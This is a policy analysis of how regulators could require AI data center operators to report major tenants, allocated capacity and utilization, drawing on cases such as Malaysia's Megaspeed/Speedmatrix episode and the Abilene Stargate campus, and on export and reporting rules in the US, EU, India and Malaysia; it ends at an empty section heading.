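# Reporting the tenants and utilization of AI data centers to regulators

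## Who uses AI data centers and what a report on them would contain

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses thousands of chips for AI computation, along with their power supply and cooling. AI developers, the companies that build models such as chatbots and image generators, need data centers to create their models and run them for customers. Many developers rent the buildings and chips they use, often through intermediaries, so the company in charge of a building may be unable to tell a government whose work is running there.

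The facility operator runs the power, cooling and physical security. A regulator could ask it to name its major tenants, state how much capacity each holds and report how heavily each uses that capacity. Whether the operator could answer depends on how the parties have divided the building among themselves.

### From the landowner to the AI developer

A landowner or property developer first secures a site and a grid connection and puts up the building. A facility operator then runs it, as owner or under a lease. A tenant contracts with the operator for space and power and moves its servers in. The tenant may use the servers itself or rent out computing time on them to cloud customers, who may resell it. The end user is the party whose work runs on the chips. For very large workloads, this is often an AI developer.

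One company can hold every role. Google designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centers and trains its own models there, so a regulator with a question about such a site has one company to ask. In a reported case from Malaysia, the roles were split among three companies. According to Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported that a local company, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data center of the Malaysian group YTL. By that account, YTL is the facility operator, Speedmatrix the tenant and Alibaba the end user. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. YTL could supply power and cooling to Speedmatrix for years without needing to know that Alibaba was the end user. Malaysian agencies were still verifying the facts in late November 2026.

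### Colocation, wholesale and cloud provision

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what data centers must report for an EU sustainability rating. Article 2 defines colocation, co-hosting and enterprise data centers. In a colocation data center, customers install and manage their own servers, storage and networks, and the operator sells them space, security, network access, power and cooling. In a co-hosting data center, the operator also supplies the servers, storage and networks, and customers run their own applications on them. An enterprise data center serves only the company that operates it.

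The Commission defines neither "wholesale" nor "cloud". Wholesale is an industry term for large-scale colocation, where a provider leases whole halls or buildings to one or a few tenants. Other colocation providers may have hundreds of customers with a few racks each. A wholesale provider could therefore list its tenants in a few lines. A cloud provider owns servers and rents out computing on them. If it also runs the building, the site fits the Commission's co-hosting category. If it leases a hall from another company, it is a colocation customer, and the companies that rent its servers have no dealings with the facility operator.

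Companies routinely lease data centers for AI work. They do so to avoid building their own or to get capacity where power is scarce, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026). The law firm was commenting on a draft White House compact of February 2026, under which technology companies would volunteer to pay for the new power their data centers need. The draft covered leased sites as well as owned ones, so a company could not have avoided its commitment by renting.

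### What the chips do and where the law draws its lines

The relevant chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models far faster than general-purpose processors. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. Facility operators plan in terms of electrical power, especially IT load, which is the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw, excluding cooling. For IT load, the European Commission separates installed power demand, the sum of the nominal demand of all the equipment in the room, from rated load, the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support. A hall with a rated load of 30 megawatts might hold servers with an installed demand of 20 megawatts that draw 12 on an ordinary day, so a regulator who asks for "capacity" without defining it could receive any of the three figures.

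Accelerators do two different jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal values over large amounts of data. Inference runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. The amount of computation grows with the size of the model, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. A single answer takes far less computation, but a popular service runs many copies of its model at once and can also occupy a lot of hardware.

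Lawmakers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough test of which models deserve extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring stricter duties once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Those duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

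Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move all three states' rules to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress has not passed it. By December 1, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

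An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak. Ten thousand of them would need about 12 days at that speed to reach the European threshold and 116 days to reach the American one. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The developer knows its own total and is responsible for counting it. A regulator without another source must rely on the developer's report.

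### The three items and their uses

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and other institutions, gave the best-known argument for using hardware as that other source. They cite four properties of computing power. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. Chips are excludable, because a supplier can deny someone a physical object far more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy and share. Computing power is also quantifiable, and only a few companies control key steps in making the chips.

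Sastry and colleagues describe several measures that would give governments more visibility into AI, including an international chip registry, privacy-preserving workload monitoring, and mandatory reports of training compute from cloud providers and AI developers. The argument for these reports applies only partly to facility operators, who are a step further from the computation. No operator can overlook a tenant that draws tens of megawatts, but operators are less able to quantify the computation. A chip's owner can measure the computation it performs, while a landlord mostly has only electricity readings. Sastry and colleagues also disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable, and they warn that reporting could leak commercial and strategic secrets. One safeguard they propose is to exempt small-scale computing.

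Because of that safeguard, the report would name only major tenants, meaning those whose contracts exceed some size. It would also give each tenant's allocated capacity, which is the power, space or number of accelerators that the contract reserves, whether or not the tenant uses it. The report would then give utilization, or how much of that capacity is in use. This figure would depend on whether the operator measures power, chip time or computation.

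A regulator might want tenant and utilization data to find large training runs that nobody has declared. A tenant that keeps 50,000 accelerators near full load for three months may well have passed 10^26 operations. If no developer linked to that tenant has declared a run, the regulator has reason to ask questions but doesn't have proof, because a large inference service could produce the same readings.

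Regulators could also use the figures to check what developers do declare. Suppose a developer reports a run and the site where it took place. Multiplying the number of accelerators there by their peak speed and the length of the run gives the most compute the site could have supplied. If the declared total is higher, part of the run took place elsewhere. If it is far lower, the regulator would not know what the rest of the hardware was doing.

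Tenants' names are the most important part of a report for export control. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which relays the national news agency Bernama. Utilization data would help detect this, because a tenant that imported thousands of chips but draws almost no power may no longer have them in the building. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put seven companies on its export blacklist, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, and Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise all the country's data center operators not to host them, lease them space or serve them, as Tan reports. An operator can follow that advice when a listed company signs the lease, but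 it is much less likely to spot one that works through another tenant.

Reports would also help officials respond to incidents. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down. Officials could enforce such orders more easily if they already knew which data centers ran the developer's models. Investigators who had traced a cyberattack to a data center would want a list of its tenants.

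### What governments require so far

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union, the United States, California nor Malaysia requires facility operators to report all three items. This comparison does not cover Chinese, Singaporean or British law, which may go further.

Most existing reporting duties came from concern about electricity and water use, and they apply to the building as a whole. Under the EU scheme, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report each year who owns and operates the site, along with its location, type, floor area, installed IT power and energy use. They do not have to name their customers, although the Commission tried to gather some customer-held data through colocation operators.

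California followed in September 2026 with AB 1577, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Whoever oversees daily operations for the whole facility must report, regardless of who rents space or hosts equipment there, according to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills* (2026). That is the same company that would report on tenants, but the summary of the required information in The National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) covers size, electrical capacity, energy, water, fuel and on-site generation and does not mention tenants.

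Bills in Congress follow the same pattern. One from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Another would have the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, collect each data center's energy use every six months. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, from late October 2026, has the strongest enforcement, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would require operators to disclose who owns the facility and how much energy and water it uses, according to Edwards's *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (2026). The building's owner is easy to identify, and in the Johor case that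 name would have led an investigator only as far as YTL.

Export law deals more directly with the tenants. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 reverses this for companies from China and certain other countries. Anyone who knows that controlled chips are going to a data center that gives such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" now needs a license. This measure combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 4,732, so the limit is roughly 2,500 H100s. At peak speed, that many chips would take about 15 months to perform 10^26 operations,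 so the limit is well below the scale of frontier training.

The rule also creates records about customers, most of which chip suppliers hold. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects a supplier to obtain and keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers. If the data center refuses to provide them, BIS expects the supplier to treat the refusal as a warning sign that it must resolve before shipping. Suppliers that use an exemption for American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil must file monthly reports that list the parties, any further end users and the number of chips. These reports can identify end users to a regulator, which the energy laws cannot do, but they do not track how heavily anyone uses the chips after delivery.

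Malaysia's plan comes closest to collecting the full set of information. Johari said on November 12, 2026 that the law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import, and he later limited the GPU count to chips under US export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry would also continually collect customer information. It is unclear whether operators would have to break down the electricity and GPU figures by tenant.

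The ministry does not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before, and confidentiality agreements bind most of them. He also said that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. The government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027.

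## Naming the tenants

Every facility operator can name the company that signed its contract, because that company pays the bills. The operator usually knows more about the tenant of a large lease. A landlord who builds for one customer borrows against years of that customer's rent and checks the customer's finances first. If the customer is a new or thinly funded subsidiary, the landlord will commonly want a parent company or a bank to guarantee the payments, and a regulator can learn more from the guarantor's name than from the tenant's.

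Operators also keep lists of the people who may enter a hall, and they can see how many racks arrive and who shipped them. These records would help an investigator, but they are poor evidence of who uses the chips. A technician on the access list may work for a maintenance contractor, and a crate from a server maker looks the same no matter who will rent the machines inside.

What else the operator knows depends on how the tenant uses the space. A subtenant takes over part of the hall. Commercial leases usually forbid this without the landlord's consent, so the operator, as landlord, tends to hear about it. A tenant's cloud customer takes no space and logs in from its own offices, so the building's staff notice at most a change in power draw or network traffic. A tenant whose lease forbids subletting can still rent every chip in the hall to one outside company.

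An operator that also sells network connections may be able to learn slightly more about its tenants. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an account of the newspaper's investigation into YTL's Johor data center, cites an analysis by the intelligence firm Infrawatch. Infrawatch found systems on YTL's network there that carried Alibaba's name, including software for monitoring data center equipment remotely. Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* reports that YTL denies its data centers helped Chinese customers obtain Nvidia chips and says it sells only space, power, cooling and connectivity. A name on a machine does not prove who runs work on it, and a colocation provider has no routine reason to check.

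### Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene

The campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI calls its flagship Stargate site has an unusually well-documented chain of contracts. Crusoe, an AI data center developer, is building it on a property called the Lancium Clean Campus. In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund roughly the first 200 megawatts. A second phase brought the project to $15 billion and 1.2 gigawatts in eight buildings, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025).

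The law firm's announcement says the whole campus is leased long-term to a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant" (one of the giant cloud companies) but does not name it. The firm's notice on the first phase, *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), does not name the tenant either, though it links the site to Stargate. Later reporting leaves little doubt that the tenant is Oracle. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega facility* reports that Crusoe and Blue Owl own the facility, and that Oracle is buying about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for it and renting the computing power to OpenAI.

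Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, still lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. It lists the site as operational, and its latest satellite image is from July 27, 2026. It gives the current IT power as 824 megawatts, the same as the projected final figure, so the eight buildings appear to be finished. In March, when only two were running, they handled both training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026).

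The same month, OpenAI and Oracle gave up a planned expansion, and Crusoe announced that it would build two more buildings next door for a second tenant, Microsoft, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). They would bring the complex to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts. As of October, the Microsoft lease was still only expected, TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* reports.

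If a form asked Crusoe only for its tenants, Crusoe would therefore list Oracle and, in time, Microsoft, but not OpenAI, even though the site is OpenAI's flagship. Regulators would learn even less about the end user from Microsoft's name, because Microsoft trains its own models and also rents computing to others. Adding a question about whether the operator knows any end user by name would take almost no effort and would put OpenAI on the form. It would not reveal an end user whom the tenant had kept hidden, since an operator who answered "unknown" would usually be telling the truth.

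### Which tenants count as major

A rule could define a major tenant by its share of the site, its megawatts or its number of accelerators. The table applies one threshold of each kind to five invented tenants. They use only Nvidia H100s, each assumed to account for 1.4 kilowatts of IT load. Half of that is the chip's rated 700 watts, given in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, and the other half is a rough allowance for the processors, memory and networking around it.

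| Tenant | Share of site | Named at 10% of the site? | Named at 10 MW? | Named at 10,000 accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company with 90 MW on a 1,000 MW campus (about 64,000 accelerators) | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI start-up with 2 MW in a 20 MW building (about 1,400) | 10% | Yes | No | No |
| AI company with 12 MW on a 200 MW site (about 8,600) | 6% | No | Yes | No |
| Bank with 15 MW of ordinary servers in a 100 MW building (none) | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
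| AI company with 9 MW in each of three 100 MW buildings (about 6,400 in each) | 9% in each | No | No | No |

The percentage rule gives the worst results. It misses the 90-megawatt tenant, which at peak speed could perform 10^26 operations (the threshold in California's and New York's laws) in about 18 days, and names the 2-megawatt tenant, which would need more than two years. A percentage measures how much a customer matters to its landlord, which is useful to a lender but largely irrelevant to a regulator looking for large training runs.

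A tenant's percentage share of a site can also change while its lease stays the same. A company that leased 150 megawatts at Abilene would hold 12.5% of the 1.2-gigawatt campus but only about 7% of the 2.1-gigawatt complex, so it would drop out of the report once Microsoft's buildings opened. If each building counted as a separate site, the same company might hold 100% of one. The rule would have to define "site" carefully, and operators would have some room to choose the definition that suited their customers.

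Counting accelerators comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but a colocation provider does not own them and would have to rely on the tenant's count. A count also ignores differences in chip performance. Epoch AI puts Abilene's computing power at the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s. If the site has roughly the 400,000 GB200s in the earlier report, each equals about 2.5 H100s, and a tenant could stay just below a 10,000-chip limit with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. The US export rule avoids this problem by counting total processing performance, but that requires the operator to know the exact model of each chip.

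Megawatts are the better threshold for a duty on facility operators, because the figure is already in the contract. Ten megawatts is a defensible starting point. An IT load of that size can run about 7,100 H100s, which would need about 160 days at peak speed to reach 10^26 operations. Hardware as efficient as Abilene's, which uses 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent based on Epoch AI's figures, would take about 94 days. A regulator would have to lower the threshold as chips improved. It should also ask whether the tenant runs accelerators, so that operators need not report the bank in the table.

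The paperwork would be manageable. Malaysia has 117 data centers with a total maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to figures from the trade minister in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). They could hold at most 2,350 tenancies of ten megawatts or more, and the true number would be far smaller.

### Shell companies, resellers and split sites

None of the three tests covers the last tenant in the table. It has 27 megawatts in total across three buildings, or about 19,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 60 days at peak speed. Training one model across the buildings requires fast links between them, so splitting the capacity places some burden on the tenant. It would hardly affect a company running an inference service or several smaller training runs.

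The obvious remedy is to add up a tenant's capacity across all sites and treat companies under common control as one tenant. An operator can do this for its own buildings, but only the regulator can do it across operators, and only if it receives or can request data on smaller tenancies. The simplest version would have operators report the full legal name, registration number and parent company of every tenant above a much lower threshold, say one megawatt, with detailed questions only about the large tenants.

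The Megaspeed case is a test of how far those steps would go. According to the New York Times, as summarized in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a regional cloud company such as Megaspeed. The cloud company would use that commitment to raise money for Nvidia chips, then find a data center operator to host them. Alibaba and its customers could use the chips remotely over cables running through Singapore to China. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware in a few years.

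Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that the US export control bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026). The newspaper asked the ministry what it had checked but had received no answer by publication.

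Under a naming duty, YTL would presumably have reported Speedmatrix as the tenant. Asking who owned Speedmatrix would have led to Megaspeed and then to Swiftdata, a Singapore company that Tan identifies as Megaspeed's parent, but not to Alibaba. Alibaba's documented link to Speedmatrix is financial. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) drew this from corporate records. The pledge is a reason to ask whether the lender uses the machines, though it does not prove that it does. A regulator would do better to ask for major secured creditors and guarantors as well as owners.

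Even ownership can be hard to establish. Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 Malaysia's company register showed its sole shareholder as WFCT Cayman Holdings, according to Tan. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts listed MSFusion as dormant, but MSFusion also agreed to buy 52.54 acres in Johor for a data center. The seller's parent company continued to describe MSFusion as part of Megaspeed. A regulator that relied on last year's filing, or on a chart from the tenant, could have misidentified who controlled the project.

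The group also dealt with several landlords. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, according to Bloomberg reporting in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. Bridge Data Centres had earmarked 68.4 megawatts at one Malaysian site for Megaspeed, but in February 2026 it told its lenders that it had reassigned the space to Zenlayer. Zenlayer is also a cloud provider and thus another intermediary, so a report naming it as the tenant would still not identify the end users.

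Lenders learned of these changes well before the government had a list. DayOne began contacting its banks on November 24, soon after the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, and said it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. Banks lending to Bridge had already tightened their loan terms because of the risk of breaching US law. Operators can evidently name their tenants to outsiders who need to know and have enough leverage, despite secrecy clauses in their leases.

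### India's customer records

India has required data centers to keep customer records since 2022, under rules from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyberattacks. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) also cover cloud providers and sellers of virtual servers and virtual private network (VPN) services. Each must record the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, its "ownership pattern", and the dates and purpose of hire. It must also record the internet addresses the customer uses and the email and internet address with which it registered.

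Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. There is no size threshold, so the records include even tenants with a single rack.

The government has to request the records. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* says the agency does not intend to collect information routinely and will ask for it case by case when there is a cyber incident. Its orders can set the format and deadline, and can require information in near real time. Anyone who refuses risks a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time) or both. CERT-In says it will use these penalties only when the failure to comply is deliberate.

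India requires cloud providers as well as landlords to keep these records, so an investigator can follow the chain of tenants downward, which a duty on landlords alone would not allow. If the Abilene site were in India, CERT-In could order Crusoe to produce its records, which would name Oracle, and then order Oracle to produce its own, which would name OpenAI. Crusoe would not need to know anything about Oracle's customers.

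The requirement is much weaker as a way to find undeclared training runs. A training run is not a cyber incident, so CERT-In would have no reason to ask for the information. The seven items also do not include capacity or utilization. According to the agency's answers to common questions, "ownership pattern" means only the type of entity and brief details of its key managers. On that reading, a data center could complete Speedmatrix's entry without mentioning Megaspeed.

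The directions had a hostile reception, mostly for reasons that have little to do with large tenants. In *Internet Impact Brief India CERT-In Cybersecurity Directions 2022*, Biyani, Robachevsky and Waghre (2022) objected mainly to the requirements that every organization set its clocks by government-approved time servers and keep logs of all its systems for 180 days. On customer records, they worried about VPN services that had promised to log nothing. The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022) reports that ExpressVPN removed its servers from India rather than comply.

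The recording duty adds little for a company that leases 20 megawatts, because it has already given its landlord its name, address and bank details. It matters more for VPNs, whose customers are mostly individuals who pay for anonymity. Providers still asked for more time to set up validation of names and addresses, and CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed that duty from late June to September 25, 2022.

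### Malaysia's planned disclosures

Malaysia wants the government to receive the information even if no incident has occurred. According to The Vanguard USA, Johari said the government needs to know where each data center is and which operators and hyperscalers are behind it, in addition to the electricity and GPU figures. When he announced the plan in November 2026, 55 of the 117 approved projects had begun operating.

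It is not yet clear who would report under Malaysia's plan, or when. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a duty on companies that apply to build data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that the government would monitor each site throughout its life. Ongoing monitoring matters much more for tenants, who may sign years after the building is approved and leave within months, as Megaspeed did at Bridge.

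The word "hyperscaler" could also leave a gap, because the giant cloud companies are the customers a government can most easily identify by other means. If the bill covers only hyperscalers, it will miss the kind of tenant that prompted it, such as Speedmatrix, which is much smaller, with 18 megawatts at DayOne. A threshold in megawatts would work better.

Johari's concern is the re-export of imported chips, which has required a Malaysian permit since July 2025. Reporting each tenant's name and the number of chips it imported would give customs officers a list to check. In a colocation building the tenant is often the importer, so the operator would have to get the count from the company being checked. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari has not said whether the law would require chip models and serial numbers or allow inspections. Without either, a tenant that imported 5,000 chips could re-export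 2,000 and still report 5,000, and the form would look correct.

Malaysia's handling of Speedmatrix shows the legal difficulty. On November 12 Johari said that if the company bought GPUs for its own use in data centers, he could not see which law would let him investigate. The next day the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. Later that month Johari referred questions about a police investigation to the Home Minister. Malaysia had no disclosure rule for operators during this period.

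Malaysia's government already has some tenant records, at least for projects that went through the country's investment authority. In November the trade ministry stated from those records that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant of any data center in Malaysia, as Tan reports. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thinks the priority should be a secure and confidential channel for operators to identify the affected sites, according to The Straits Times.

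### Tenant names in public filings

Some tenants' names are already public, usually because investors need them. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed before going public in 2025 that Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Microsoft was renting computing from CoreWeave, not space from a data center's landlord, and the disclosure doesn't identify any buildings, so a regulator would still have to ask which halls held Microsoft's work.

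Stock exchange filings can also reveal a tenant or buyer by accident. Malaysians could read about MSFusion's land purchase because the seller's parent company, the listed developer Crescendo, had to report that MSFusion was 225.9 million ringgit behind on its payments. MSFusion paid in full by September 9, 2026. The Business Times reported that Crescendo's announcement did not identify the source of the money.

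Companies often do not name their tenants when they are not required to. Crusoe did not identify a customer in its filings with Texas regulators for two large buildings in Jayton, or specify whether it will run the site itself, TechRadar reports. In Wyoming, Crusoe worked on a 1.8-gigawatt campus for a tenant it would not name, then paused construction at the client's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. Google bought the site five months later, according to CNA's *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe*. It is still not public whether Google was the unnamed client.

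## Reporting how much capacity each tenant holds

A facility operator nearly always has a capacity figure for each tenant, because the rent depends on it. Large colocation leases usually charge for each kilowatt of power that the operator keeps available, whether or not the tenant draws it. A regulator interested in AI training would rather know how many operations per second the tenant's hardware can perform. To calculate that, the regulator needs the type and number of the tenant's chips, which the operator may not know.

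### Megawatts, chips and operations per second

The contracted power is written in the lease, so both the operator and the tenant know the figure. It can be much larger than the capacity installed so far. In March 2026, only two of Abilene's eight buildings were running, although Oracle's lease covered all eight. A report should therefore separate the power the operator has delivered from the power it has promised for later.

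The operator's engineers know the rated IT load of each hall because they run the power and cooling systems that set it. In a shared hall, the operator can work out a tenant's portion by adding up the capacity of the circuits that feed the tenant's racks. Racks often have two feeds, either of which can carry the whole load, so counting both would double the reported capacity.

Installed IT load is harder for a colocation provider to know, because only the tenant has a reliable inventory of its servers. Providers often review equipment lists before a tenant moves in, to check weight and heat, but the lists go out of date as tenants replace servers.

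The number of accelerators also comes from the server owner, because chip suppliers know how many they sold but not always where the chips ended up. The unit can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a module that combines one CPU with two GPUs, so a tenant with 10,000 modules has 20,000 GPUs. The 400,000 "GB200 chips" in press reports about Abilene must be single GPUs, because with 400,000 modules the site's 824 megawatts would provide only about one kilowatt per GPU, less than the 1.2 kilowatts that the GPU alone can draw.

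Anyone who knows the chip model and the count can calculate the theoretical operations per second by multiplying the count by the chip's peak speed. That speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Most accelerators perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Manufacturers also quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros and are typically double the "dense" speeds. For a single GPU in a GB200, the published speeds range from 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for dense 16-bit calculations to 10 × 10^15 for 8-bit calculations with sparsity.

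The US export rules reduce the problem by using total processing performance, which is a chip's dense speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800, not 4,732. The rules' limit of 12 million units therefore equals about 760 H100s, not 2,500. That many H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

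### Converting a lease into computing power

The speeds and rated power in the table are the manufacturers' figures. The IT load per accelerator is an estimate, calculated by dividing the maximum draw of a complete server or rack by the number of accelerators inside, then adding a tenth for the network and storage around it. For example, an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator. The estimate for Ironwood, Google's accelerator, starts from the company's statement that a group of 9,216 chips uses nearly 10 megawatts.

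| Accelerator | Dense 16-bit speed (10^15 operations a second) | Rated power of the chip | IT load per accelerator | Number needed for 10^20 operations a second | IT load needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.31 | 400 W | 0.9 kW | 321,000 | 290 MW |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 700 W | 1.4 kW | 101,000 | 140 MW |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU (2024) | 2.5 | 1,200 W | 1.8 kW | 40,000 | 72 MW |
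| Nvidia GB300, per GPU (2025) | 2.5 | 1,400 W | 2.1 kW | 40,000 | 84 MW |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2.3 | Not published | 1.2 kW | 43,000 | 52 MW |

The conversion can be tested on Abilene, where estimates exist for both the power and the chips. Dividing the site's 824 megawatts of IT power by 1.8 kilowatts per GPU gives about 458,000 GPUs, which together can perform 1.1 × 10^21 operations a second. The reported number of GPUs is about 400,000, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents comes to 1.0 × 10^21 operations a second. The method overestimates the GPU count by around 14%, probably because storage and ordinary servers use more of the power than the table allows. Epoch AI presumably relied on the same published chip speeds, so its estimate is not a fully independent check.

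A regulator who started from the campus's advertised 1.2 gigawatts would have made a much larger error. That figure appears to include cooling and other building systems, so treating it as IT load would give 667,000 GPUs, two-thirds too many.

The type of chip matters most for tenants near a threshold. If the 68.4 megawatts that Bridge Data Centres set aside for Megaspeed were all IT load, they could run H100s with a combined speed of 4.8 × 10^19 operations a second, or GB200s with 9.5 × 10^19. Counting 8-bit operations would double the GB200 figure to 1.9 × 10^20. Whether Megaspeed exceeded a threshold of 10^20 would therefore depend on the chip and the precision, and Bridge would not have needed to know either to write the lease.

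### Why a megawatt threshold goes out of date

The IT load needed for 10^20 operations per second fell from about 290 megawatts with the A100 to 72 with the GB200. Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 140 megawatts when the H100 was the best chip on the market, to catch clusters of that speed. A tenant with GB200s could now stay just below the threshold with almost twice the computing power it was meant to catch.

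The power needed for a given amount of computing doesn't fall steadily. A GB300 draws more power than a GB200 and is no faster at 16 bits, because Nvidia put the improvement into 4-bit arithmetic, which is mostly useful for inference. A regulator therefore can't simply cut the megawatt figure by a fixed percentage each year.

Stating a threshold as a number of a named chip fixes the computing power, but other models have to be converted to that chip. The Commerce Department did this in a draft export rule that it abandoned in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft had a tier for shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s. That is about 2.5 × 10^18 dense 16-bit operations a second. A supplier of Google or AMD chips would have needed a conversion table to find out which tier its shipment fell into.

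It would be better to set the threshold in operations per second at a stated precision and have the regulator publish the equivalent in megawatts every year, based on the most efficient chip on sale. Operators would then only need to compare each lease with one number. A tenant with older chips could avoid the duty by disclosing its chip models and counts, so the company that has the information would have to prove the exception. For 10^20 operations per second, the published figure today would be about 50 megawatts if it included Google's chip and about 70 if it included only Nvidia's.

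### The 2024 US proposal

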